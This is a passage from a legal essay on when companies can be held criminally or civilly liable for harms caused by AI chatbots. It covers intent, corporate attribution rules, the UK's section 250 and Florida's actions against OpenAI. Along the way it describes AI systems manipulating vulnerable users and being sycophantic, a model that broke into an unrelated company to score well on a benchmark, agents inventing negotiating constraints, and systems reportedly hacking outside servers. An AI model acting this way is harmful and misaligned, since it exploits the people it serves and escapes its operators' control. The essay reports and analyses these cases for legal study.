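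Hilbert accepts that a system would break the chain if it could replace its own objective with one that did not derive from any human goal, but argues that no existing system can do this. If one AI model scores another's answers during training, the chain gets longer but does not break, because people set up the scoring model. This is the most useful part of the argument, because it rules out the excuse that the machine acted on its own, and a court can use it to identify whose decisions to examine.

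But a chain of deliberate choices is not enough to make its result intentional. An engineer may choose every bolt in a bridge deliberately, and the bridge may still collapse because she miscalculated a load. Her intentional acts led to the collapse, but she did not intend it. If deliberate choices were enough, nearly every accident with a manufactured object would be intentional.

Hilbert's own comparison with parents supports the same conclusion. Parents choose their child's school, rules and rewards, and they may be liable if the child bullies someone online. Hilbert cites a case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise their child once they had notice of the bullying. Their fault lies in what they did after they learned of it, and no one would say that they intended the bullying because they had intended the upbringing.

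The idea of grading responsibility by specificity comes from an analogy with dice. A manufacturer who makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, and so acts with purpose as to that result. A manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is about right for five sixes, but for five of any one number it is about 0.08%. The manufacturer intended the die and its odds, and perhaps should have warned buyers about the streak. Hilbert describes a language model as a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped by choosing the data and training process, without choosing the words that any user receives.

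A die's maker can calculate the odds of a streak, but a companion company can find out how often its chatbot will tell a user that nobody else understands them only by observing it. Also, a company with a more specific intention can be less to blame. One company might instruct its chatbot to end every conversation with "Talk to you tomorrow?" because a manager thinks it sounds friendly. That intention is specific but nearly innocent. Another company might choose a vague objective such as "time spent" after reading the research on vulnerable users. Its intention is far less specific, but its conduct is much worse because of what it knew.

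### Means, side effects and virtual certainty

Hilbert gives an argument for treating the manipulation itself as intended. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote a classic study of intention, thought it nonsense for people to claim they don't intend the means they take to their chosen ends. If the company wanted high ratings, and manipulation was how it got them, then perhaps it intended the manipulation too.

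But Anscombe's remark is about means that a person takes, and in training a person sets the end while the process finds the means. Someone who asks a taxi driver to get her to the station quickly has not chosen to run a red light, even if the driver does. Things would be different if she had said "whatever it takes", if she knew that this driver always ran red lights, or if the station were too far away for any lawful driver to reach in time. A company might come close to that last case if it demanded that 95% of lonely users return every night.

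According to Hilbert, an operator in 2026 switched off a GPT model's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security benchmark. The model treated breaking into an unrelated company as the fastest route and kept up the intrusion for four and a half days. The operator wanted a good score and a measure of the model's raw ability. It would be strange to say that it intended the break-in, although switching off the controls is a strong reason to find the operator at fault.

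To tell an aim from a side effect, we can ask whether the plan would have failed if the effect had not happened. If the companion chatbot had earned the same ratings with good conversation, the company would have been just as pleased, or more so, so manipulation was not part of its aim. By the same test, a roofer who tips his tiles onto a crowded pavement does not aim to hurt anyone, since he would be glad if everyone got out of the way.

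Yet the law still holds the roofer responsible. English courts sometimes treat a foreseen side effect as intended, which lawyers call oblique intent. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may do this only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated that it was. The *Model Penal Code* classes similar awareness as knowledge, not purpose. American tort law has a rule comparable to the English one. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that a defendant can intend a harm without wanting it if they knew with substantial certainty that it would follow.

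Choosing ratings as a training signal falls well short of this standard. The company's researchers know that such training can lead a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people, but the severe cases in the laboratory evidence involved simulated users. A reasonable person who had read that evidence would see a serious risk but not a virtual certainty. Someone who saw the risk and ignored it might be reckless. But if the executive read the complaints and checked the conversations, she would know that the chatbot was already manipulating people. If she kept it running unchanged, she would be practically certain that the manipulation would continue, and oblique intent would become arguable.

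Scale complicates this, because a company with enough users can be virtually certain that its product will seriously harm someone without having any idea who. In the example, the chatbot seriously harms 20 of its 1,000,000 users. If the company knew that rate and treated each user's risk as independent, it would put the chance of nobody being seriously harmed at about two in a billion. But a large carmaker is also virtually certain that some of its customers will die in its cars, and hardly anyone thinks that it intends their deaths. If knowing the statistics were enough for intention, any company that sold enough of a slightly dangerous product would intend injuries.

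It therefore matters whether a charge or claim is about the breakdowns or the manipulation. The breakdowns are rare and unpredictable, but the manipulation is common, reaching 20,000 people whom the company could identify from their conversations. A company that had read those conversations and done nothing would find it harder to deny that it meant to keep manipulating users than that it meant 20 of them to break down.

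Hilbert's argument explicitly requires only that someone's deliberate decisions made the kind of harm foreseeable, not that anyone fully intended it. Hilbert's example is a companion chatbot that told a teenager to "come home" to it shortly before he died. Nobody had given it the objective of encouraging suicide, but people had designed it for intimacy, left out safeguards and released it to vulnerable users. Hilbert argues that whoever sets a goal bears more responsibility when a system meets it in an unexpected way.

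This reply answers the objection about means and side effects, but it changes the argument. If a company is at fault because of what it knew or should have known about a category of harm, then its fault is recklessness or negligence, and the intention behind the objective no longer plays a part. It also isn't obvious why surprise should increase anyone's responsibility, since the difficulty of foreseeing a behaviour usually counts in the defendant's favour. Surprise makes things worse only for people who had reason to expect surprises and took no precautions, and their fault is again a lack of care.

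### Intent as a legal tool

Some lawyers think that looking for a mental state is a mistake. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have always used intent as a tool to allocate responsibility, and that they routinely infer or impute it without establishing what anyone actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, and the court held him to it because his words and conduct reasonably looked serious. American statutes also let software form contracts with no human watching. So a court can ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule it is applying, without deciding whether the system really has intentions, and then attribute the conduct to the people or company behind it.

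Gervais and Nay present two experiments to show that AI systems behave in ways from which courts usually infer purpose. In one, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. Over 50 trials, it often changed its methods but never changed its goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat such behaviour as intentional: how autonomously the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is.

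The companion chatbot scores highly on all five. It chooses its own words, pursues its goal through many conversations, invites emotional reliance, works in ways nobody can fully explain and talks to vulnerable people. But only autonomy and persistence have much to do with purpose, and they are features of the chatbot, not of its designers. Inviting reliance might be evidence of what the designers wanted. Opacity is not evidence of what anyone wanted, and is at most a reason to make the company explain itself. A risky setting is a reason to demand more care.

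Gervais and Nay say that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and they warn that stretching mens rea could undermine the credibility of criminal law. For criminal cases, they prefer to ask whether a developer or deployer was reckless in releasing a system, given what it knew about the system. For example, a company that has seen its agents invent budget limits would struggle to claim that it didn't expect them to do so with a customer.

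Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat features of an AI system as evidence about the people who made it. What the system is built to pursue bears on their intent, what it can predict bears on what they could foresee, and its safeguards bear on how careful they were. Evidence of what it is built to pursue can be found in documents and code that a claimant can demand, such as the reward function or fine-tuning data. A reward function that explicitly rewards getting round copyright protection is direct evidence that someone intended infringement. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence instead.

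That concession fits the companion company. Its objective is to earn high ratings, and an honest company could have the same one. An objective that gave extra reward whenever a user who had said goodbye stayed another ten minutes would be much more damaging, because it would show that somebody wanted the chatbot to work against a decision the user had already made, even if nobody had specified the guilt trips. For objectives between these two, such as total time spent, the surrounding records of who suggested the measure, what they expected it to do and whether anyone objected matter more.

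Critics can fairly say that functional accounts rename negligence as intent. This matters because, as Gervais and Nay point out, intentional wrongs bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. A company that merely failed to check its chatbot would face the same penalties as one that set out to exploit people. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a simpler approach in a 2024 article that Gervais and Nay criticize. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and say the law can either ascribe an intention to such agents or hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Under the second option, a court can find fault without attributing a purpose to anyone.

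Gervais and Nay can reply that courts already use fictions about intent, so one more would do little damage, but most of their examples depend on a real person's state of mind. Wilful blindness applies to someone who suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. Substantial certainty requires a person who knew what would happen. In criminal cases, *respondeat superior* requires an employee with a guilty mind. *Lucy v. Zehmer* protects someone who relied on a promise, without blaming anyone. The main exception is collective knowledge, which combines what several employees knew, and Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality would go further.

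Without such a theory, choosing ratings as a training signal is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. The companion company's accusers would do better to look for an employee who learned what the chatbot was doing and had the power to stop it.

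## Holding a company to account through one guilty person

American and English courts both look for a guilty employee whose crime they can attribute to the company, but they have disagreed about which employees count.

### Which employees count

The American rule, *respondeat superior*, entered federal criminal law through *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Federal law required railways to charge every shipper the published rate. Managers in the New York Central's traffic department secretly refunded part of it to companies shipping sugar, and the government prosecuted both the railway and one of the managers. The railway argued that a fine would punish shareholders who had authorized nothing. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that corporations by then carried on most business and that the government would lose its only effective means of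 stopping the refunds if corporations could not be held criminally liable.

To use the rule today, a prosecutor must prove that one employee committed the whole offence, including its mental element, while doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. The company is usually liable even if it had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His superiors had told him not to do this, but the appeals court still upheld the company's conviction.

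In the leading English case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and ran out of the reduced packs. An assistant put out ordinary ones, the store manager failed to notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. The pricing offence did not require a guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and the mistake was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords ruled for Tesco, holding that the store manager was another person. He ran one of several hundred shops, and only the directors, and perhaps a few others to whom they had handed over real control, acted as the company.

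An American court applying *respondeat superior* would have treated the manager's carelessness as Tesco's. The English rule is also much harder on small firms than on large ones. If the founder of a five-person start-up sets the training objective, reads the complaints and approves each release, her guilty mind is the company's. In a large firm, junior staff do most of that work, and their guilty minds do not count as the company's. Osborne Clarke notes that courts had found even a chief executive might lack the authority for their alleged dishonesty to count as the firm's.

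### When no employee committed the wrong

Both rules start from an employee who committed the offence. Diamantis, in a post on Oxford Law Blogs, argues that *respondeat superior* therefore fails when an algorithm does the wrong. The rule attributes an employee's state of mind to the company, but an algorithm is not an employee and has no state of mind. In one of his examples, competing retailers' pricing algorithms all arrive at the same inflated price. If the retailers' sales managers had agreed on that price, their employers would be guilty of price-fixing, but if the algorithms reached it by themselves, prosecutors can't point to an agreement.

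Criminal courts have long held that someone who commits a crime through a small child or a trained animal commits it personally. By the same reasoning, an engineer who builds a chatbot to trick pensioners out of their savings is as guilty as if he had telephoned them himself, and his employer is guilty through him. Diamantis accepts that *respondeat superior* works in such cases, but thinks that most cases will involve no guilty employee.

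The prosecutor's task is a little easier if the offence requires only recklessness. However, Diamantis points out that many of the most significant corporate offences require purpose or knowledge, and that an algorithm can cause harm even when everyone who worked on it was careful. He also worries that a company sheds some of its liability when it replaces staff with software, which gives it a reason to deploy the software before anyone has tested it properly.

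Diamantis proposes treating a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as having whatever state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. Suppose the companion company paid a woman to talk to its users, and week after week she used the chatbot's lines only on the lonely ones. A jury would readily infer that she knew what she was doing. Under Diamantis's proposal, the company would be in the same legal position if its chatbot did this, so it would gain no legal advantage by automating her job.

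But the inference about the woman is sound only because people who behave that way usually know what they are doing. The chatbot arrived at the same sentences through rounds of training on ratings, possibly without anyone at the company noticing. Under the proposal, a court would convict the company of an intention that no person had. That may be tolerable for a fine, but it is harder to defend for a crime meant to condemn the offender. Diamantis also proposes this as a reform, so it doesn't help a prosecutor working under existing law.

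### What section 250 changes

The UK Parliament has loosened the English rule in two steps. Under a 2023 statute, a company commits certain economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting, if one of its senior managers does. Since June 2026, as the law firm CMS explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 250 of that Act has extended this liability to every criminal offence.

A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. Osborne Clarke suggests that regional managers and heads of business divisions could qualify. The manager in the Tesco case probably still wouldn't, since one shop in several hundred is hardly a substantial part of the business.

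The manager must also be acting within their actual or apparent authority, but no one need have authorized the crime itself. The act only has to belong to a type of activity that the manager was there to carry out, as when a finance director lies about the company's accounts. Unlike the American rule, section 250 does not require any intention to benefit the company, so a company can even be guilty of a fraud against itself. Section 250 also has no defence for companies with good compliance programmes, although prosecutors will consider such a programme when deciding whether to bring a case. They may bring few cases, given that Osborne Clarke reported in July 2026 that nobody had yet used the 2023 version, which had been in force since December 2023.

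The extension beyond economic crime matters for manipulative chatbots because their worst effects may not be financial. CMS notes that section 250 covers offences against the person. In *R v Burstow* (1997), the House of Lords upheld a stalker's conviction for inflicting grievous bodily harm on a woman who developed severe depression, although he had not attacked her physically. The offence requires only that the defendant foresaw some harm, not serious harm. A senior manager who knowingly let a chatbot drive people towards a breakdown might conceivably commit it, and since June the company would then be guilty too.

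Parliament has widened the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, but section 250 still requires one senior manager to commit the whole offence. If one manager knows about the complaints and another approves the releases, neither may have committed a crime, in which case the company hasn't either.

### Florida's search for someone to blame

Prosecutors in Florida are trying to find a guilty person at OpenAI. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the company after prosecutors read ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), his office's announcement, quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person it would be facing murder charges. Florida law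 treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal in it. Investigators have demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten harm, charts naming its executives and senior managers on three dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

Naming the people involved may not be enough, because American courts generally require an aider to have wanted the crime to succeed, not just to have known about it, as Just Security explains in *Artificial Guilt*. Prosecutors convicted executives of the classified-advertising site Backpage under a statute with a similar requirement, after showing that its staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. The government also prosecuted FedEx, alleging that it kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. But FedEx had given those pharmacies the same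 service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

OpenAI's position has something in common with both. ChatGPT is a general service like FedEx's, but the advice Florida describes was specific, covering how to operate a handgun and when the student union was busiest. Specific help is usually good evidence of purpose, because a person who gives it knows what it is for. But this advice came from software, so prosecutors would still have to find an employee who knew about the conversations and wanted the attack to happen. In September the investigation was still open and had expanded to the killing of two students at the University of South Florida.

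The state's civil lawsuit, filed on 1 June 2026, comes closer to the subject of manipulation. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the state wants to hold personally liable. It alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It also alleges that he overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test GPT-4o before its launch in spring 2024, and that the company spent one week on testing that should have taken months.

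Florida further alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy "to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". OpenAI says a 2025 update made the chatbot too agreeable by accident. The state's main evidence of purpose is the chatbot's behaviour, such as suggesting ways to continue a conversation, and the money that longer conversations bring in. Training on users' approval could produce the same behaviour without anyone planning it. The allegation that Altman overruled the testers is much more specific, but it concerns the original launch, about a year before the update. It may show that he accepted risks in general, but it doesn't show that he knew about, or wanted, the flattery that the update brought.

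Florida may not need to show that. Its consumer-protection statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, but defines a violation as willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Someone who was merely careless can meet that definition. The suit's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Altman's alleged role mainly affects whether he must pay as well as the company.

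The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproved. In September a federal judge returned it to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the attorney general asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The request also cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into outside servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). These incidents raise the same difficulty, because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access.

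### Proposals to change the law

On 8 September, Uthmeier also proposed a new criminal statute to penalize companies whose AI systems take part in crimes, including companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) lists heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly a suspension of business in the state. His office had not yet drafted the bill, which the state legislature would have to pass.

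The most important detail is what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. Uthmeier's office did not specify this, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). His remarks are consistent with two approaches. He asked how aware executives were of the chatbot's behaviour and how involved they were, which suggests a statute that still depends on finding a guilty executive. Such a statute might make punishment heavier but would do little about manipulation that nobody at the company knew of. He also said that a chatbot can't be charged but the corporation that designed and trained it can. If legislators took that literally, the company would answer for the chatbot much as it answers for an employee. They would then have to decide how a court should establish the mental element of a crime in which only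 the chatbot took part, or drop the requirement.

Some US senators have similar aims. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 a bipartisan group called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when the systems are misused. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. The proposal is not yet law. Civil liability could give companies much of that incentive without requiring a guilty person, but a criminal provision would raise the same question as Florida's.

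### Who would be guilty at the companion company

On the facts as they stand, nobody at the companion company has committed a crime that requires knowledge or recklessness.

| Who | Have they committed such a crime? | Would their crime count under *respondeat superior*? | Under the identification doctrine? | Under section 250? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward team | No, they have seen no sign of manipulation | Yes | No | Only if one of them runs a substantial part of the business |
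| The researchers | No, they know the general risk but have no part in the releases | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The support staff | No, they know of the complaints but not the cause | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| The executive | No, she has seen neither the research nor the complaints | Yes | Perhaps, if the board has given her full control | Very probably |

The American rule covers all four groups, so a small change in the facts could make the company guilty. Suppose one of the researchers also worked on the reward team. She would be setting up the training while aware that such training can teach a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people. If she ignored that risk, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. Her junior position would protect the company in England, both before and after section 250, but not under the American rule.

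Her recklessness would still be hard to prove, because she would know only about a general tendency. Just Security describes a California case, *People v. Knoller*, in which two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Their owner had been warned repeatedly about these particular dogs, which had threatened people or got out of control about 30 times, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The researcher is more like someone who has read that the breed can be dangerous. The support staff know about specific incidents, as the dogs' owner did, but they don't know what is causing them.

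Suppose instead that a support supervisor reads the complaints, looks up the conversations and emails the executive a summary. The executive reads it, understands that the chatbot is pushing lonely people away from their families, realizes that some of them may break down, and keeps it running because retention is up. She is now knowingly risking serious harm. An American prosecutor could attribute any resulting crime to the company, since she made the decision as part of her job and for the company's benefit. But many American assault statutes cover only physical injury, so the prosecutor might have to charge fraud instead. An English prosecutor could rely on section 250 and the offence in *Burstow*. Before June 2026 the prosecutor would have had to show that the executive was the company's directing mind, which would have been difficult if she ran one product and the board made the important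 decisions.

Even then, the company would be guilty only for what happened after she read the email. The prosecutor would have to identify at least one user whose breakdown the chatbot caused after that point.

The executive might try to protect herself by telling the support staff never to send complaints to her, but a court might call that wilful blindness. If instead the complaints never reach her because the support staff work in another office and report to someone else, she hasn't deliberately avoided them.

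## Adding together what different employees knew

The complaints and the researchers' warnings never reached the companion company's executive, though nobody there hid the complaints from her. The theory of collective knowledge, which adds up what all of a company's employees know, is meant for companies like this one.

### The bank and its good customer

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. Wilfully failing to do so was a felony if it formed part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer, handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000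 in cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Prosecutors charged McDonough and two former head tellers along with the bank. All three individuals were cleared, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

The trial judge had given the jury separate instructions on knowledge and on wilfulness. Jurors could find that the bank knew about the reporting rule if any one employee knew about it at work. They could also add up what several employees knew. If one knew one part of the rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew the whole rule.

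Jurors could also find wilfulness in two ways, either because an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank as an organisation had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To decide whether the bank had been indifferent, they were to look at how it taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it, responded to warnings and carried out its own policies.

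The bank argued on appeal that these instructions let the jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed. The judges reasoned that large companies divide both work and knowledge among their employees, and that a company should not escape liability because no single employee knew all the relevant facts. They called the instruction on collective knowledge "not only proper but necessary". They also approved the instruction on flagrant indifference, because the Supreme Court had already accepted a similar definition of wilfulness for regulatory offences.

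Adding together what employees knew therefore helped to prove only that the bank knew the rule. Prosecutors still had to prove wilfulness, and they had good evidence of it. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected McDonough was a bookmaker trying to avoid the reports.

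According to the First Circuit's opinion, both head tellers knew what McDonough was doing and knew about the bank's duty to report. Lawyers often remember the case as one in which nobody knew all the relevant facts, and Diamantis describes it that way, with some employees knowing about the cheques and others knowing the rule. The court approved adding together what different employees knew, but it did not clearly need to. The case is therefore weaker support than its reputation suggests for convicting a company in which no employee knew enough.

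### The courts that refused

The most thorough rejection of the theory came in a civil case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, known as SAIC, had a contract to advise the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials, and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. It was also working for businesses involved in such recycling. The government sued for breach of contract and under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The jury awarded $78 for the breach of contract. Under the False Claims Act, which triples the damages and adds penalties, the total came to about $6.5 million, but the government could recover that only if SAIC had acted "knowingly."

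The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit set aside the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. It objected mainly that the jury could have held SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. An innocent failure to communicate would then count as fraud, which the court described as liability for "negligence or mistake by another name". The court also objected that the pool included the knowledge of potentially thousands of ordinary employees as well as the company's officers.

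The First Circuit had worried that companies could escape liability by dividing knowledge among their employees. The D.C. Circuit thought Congress had already dealt with this problem in the False Claims Act, which defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A jury could find either if a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false. The judges thought the evidence might support such a finding against SAIC, or a finding that individual employees knew about the conflicts.

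The D.C. Circuit distinguished the earlier case by saying that guilty intent there had depended on specific employees. This overlooks that the Boston jury could also find flagrant indifference in the organisation itself. Both courts would let a jury hold a company responsible for organising itself badly enough, but they disagree about whether the jury may then say the company knew something that no employee knew.

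The D.C. Circuit had already held in *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996) that several employees' negligent acts cannot be combined to create a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, it doubted the theory that a company intends to defraud the public whenever its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know. The court decided SAIC's case on the wording of one civil statute, so the ruling does not settle what criminal courts may do.

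### What can be added up

Part of the disagreement arises because people use one name for three different claims:

- **Adding facts.** One employee knows that users' ratings feed the training, and another knows that relatives are complaining, so the company knows both things.
- **Adding states of mind.** Several employees are each a little careless, so the company is reckless.
- **Adding one person's knowledge to another's intention.** A copywriter at the companion company publishes a page promising that the chatbot never pressures anyone to stay, and believes it. The support staff know otherwise, so the company intended to deceive its customers.

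Adding together the facts that different employees knew is the easiest kind of combination to defend. Diamantis points out that whatever a person knows must be true, and true things cannot contradict each other. A court can therefore list everything the employees knew without having to choose between conflicting claims. It cannot do this with beliefs, because some are false and two employees may believe opposite things.

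Intentions are even harder to combine than knowledge. If a teller deliberately fails to file a report while her supervisor intends every transaction to be reported, the doctrine provides no way to decide what the bank intended. Diamantis also imagines tellers intentionally cashing two cheques for $5,500 each. The bank's guilt might depend on whether it intended to hand over $11,000 or only to hand over $5,500 twice.

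Carelessness by ten employees does not add up to recklessness either, because a reckless person must be aware of the risk and none of them noticed it. Their failures may show that the company is badly run, as employees' failures did at the ferry company, but then the company is at fault for how it is run.

A verdict of fraud is more tempting in the copywriter's case, because the page was false and someone at the company knew it, but it would condemn the company for a lie that nobody told. The copywriter was honest, and the support staff did not write the page. The customers were still misled, and a court might well order the company to compensate them under a rule that doesn't require dishonesty.

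Adding together what employees knew can therefore be enough for an offence that requires only knowledge, but it does not establish purpose or fully establish recklessness. A court might say that the company was aware of a risk because its employees knew the relevant facts between them, but somebody, or something about the organisation, must still have disregarded that risk. In the bank's case, the instruction on flagrant indifference was meant to fill a similar gap.

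### Whether the company should have connected the facts

Even the defensible version of the theory applies only if the company had some duty to bring the facts together. The First Circuit quoted an earlier judgment saying that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees and is responsible for "their failure to act accordingly". That makes sense for a bank, because the law required it to report large cash withdrawals, and it could not do so unless the people who handled the cash also understood the rule.

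SAIC also had a specific duty, since it had promised to disclose its conflicts of interest. But the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress wanted to impose only a "limited duty to inquire", so a company that made reasonable inquiries and missed something would not be liable. The companion company's duty to compare complaints with research is probably less specific than either. The company may owe its users a general duty of reasonable care, but a court that relied on that duty would be deciding whether the company was negligent.

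Connor Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* makes the duty part of the doctrine. Elliott draws on management cybernetics, the study of how large organisations regulate themselves, and would allow the instruction only if a company's internal controls had become too weak to handle its legal obligations. This would protect SAIC if its compliance system was adequate. But a court would already have found the company's organisation seriously deficient before adding together what its employees knew, so the adding would serve mainly to satisfy a statute that requires knowledge. Supporters can reply that this is worth doing because otherwise a company could escape such statutes by being disorganised.

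Having information is also different from knowing what it implies. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* opens with a person who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and has to say whether this makes at least five dollars. Most people have all the information they need but don't know the answer until they do the sum, which comes to $4.94. Diamantis wants courts to consider how much effort it would take a company to work something out, and how obvious the answer would be.

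The effort would be small at the companion company, where a researcher who spent an afternoon reading the complaints might recognize the pattern. It is less clear that the answer was obvious, because a support worker who reads that a woman's brother has stopped answering her calls since he began using the chatbot may take this for a family quarrel. The company's facts also don't combine as neatly as the three sums of money. Someone who knew everything that all four groups knew would strongly suspect that the chatbot was exploiting lonely users, but would have to look at the conversations to be sure.

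In a 1992 insurance case that Diamantis cites, a federal judge warned that attributing every employee's knowledge to a company, down to the newest recruit's, would "likely paralyze" it, as managers tried to keep track of everything. In *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Diamantis argues that the test for what a company knows should vary with its industry, size and complexity. A start-up with twelve employees in one room has little excuse for failing to connect two facts, while a company with 50,000 has a better excuse but can also afford to pay someone to look for connections.

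### The incentive not to know

Suppose a rival company sells an identical chatbot and receives identical complaints, but employs no researchers. If a court added together what each company's employees knew, it would find that the companion company knew this kind of training can lead a chatbot to exploit vulnerable users, and that the rival did not. The company that studied the problem would look guiltier than the one that didn't, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it to close the research team.

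A defender of collective knowledge could answer that the company only has to act on what its researchers find. That is good advice when warnings reach the people in charge, but the theory is designed for companies where they don't. Managers who are unsure that every warning will get through may prefer not to do the research that produces them. A better answer is that the rival could have read the same published research. A court could take that into account, but it would then be judging the rival by what it should have known.

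Other rules of attribution also reward ignorance. Diamantis observes that if only senior people's knowledge counts, a company gains by keeping them uninformed. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, Diamantis argues that under *respondeat superior* a company automatically wins when knowledge is dispersed among its staff, so it gains by splitting up the work. Collective knowledge removes that advantage, but a company can still gain by never collecting the information.

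The doctrine of wilful blindness removes part of that advantage. Simon's *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity* calls deliberate ignorance a recurring theme of scandals from Watergate to Enron. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that suspicion combined with deliberate avoidance could substitute for actual knowledge. The Supreme Court tightened the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), requiring that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

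Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, gives an example from a drug trial. A data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect and tells her manager that a simple test would confirm it. The manager fears the result would delay the drug's approval and tells her to keep to the agreed analysis and stop chasing "statistical ghosts". If the drug later injures patients, the company can hardly use its ignorance as a defence.

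The rival chatbot company would be in a similar position if its managers suspected that the chatbot was exploiting people and decided for that reason not to hire researchers. It would not be wilfully blind if they never thought about it, or if the person who had the suspicion was not the one who prevented the research. For example, the data scientist might keep her worry to herself, and a finance manager who has never heard of it might cut her budget for unrelated reasons. He would have prevented the test, but not to avoid learning the result. To call the company wilfully blind, a court would have to combine the two employees' states of mind.

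Two of the doctrine's critics, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, would allow courts to add up employees' knowledge only if the company had deliberately structured itself to stop information from flowing. Diamantis objects that this is circular, because a court would need to know the company's state of mind to decide whether the structure was deliberate. A prosecutor could avoid the circularity by finding a particular manager who designed the structure for that purpose, but would then be back to looking for one guilty person.

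### What the company's computers hold

Companies also keep a great deal of information that no employee has in mind. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis borrows the extended mind thesis from philosophy. It holds that a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a rolodex or a calculator, if they help enough with thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed the thesis in 1998, imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up later. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

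Diamantis concludes that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers. This conclusion fits the proposal to treat a company the same whether employees or algorithms do its work.

The difficulty is deciding which stored information counts. A large company may hold billions of messages, and few people would say that it knows what is in all of them. Perrier proposes to measure how close a company is to knowing something by how quickly and reliably it could find out. For each method of finding out, the score is

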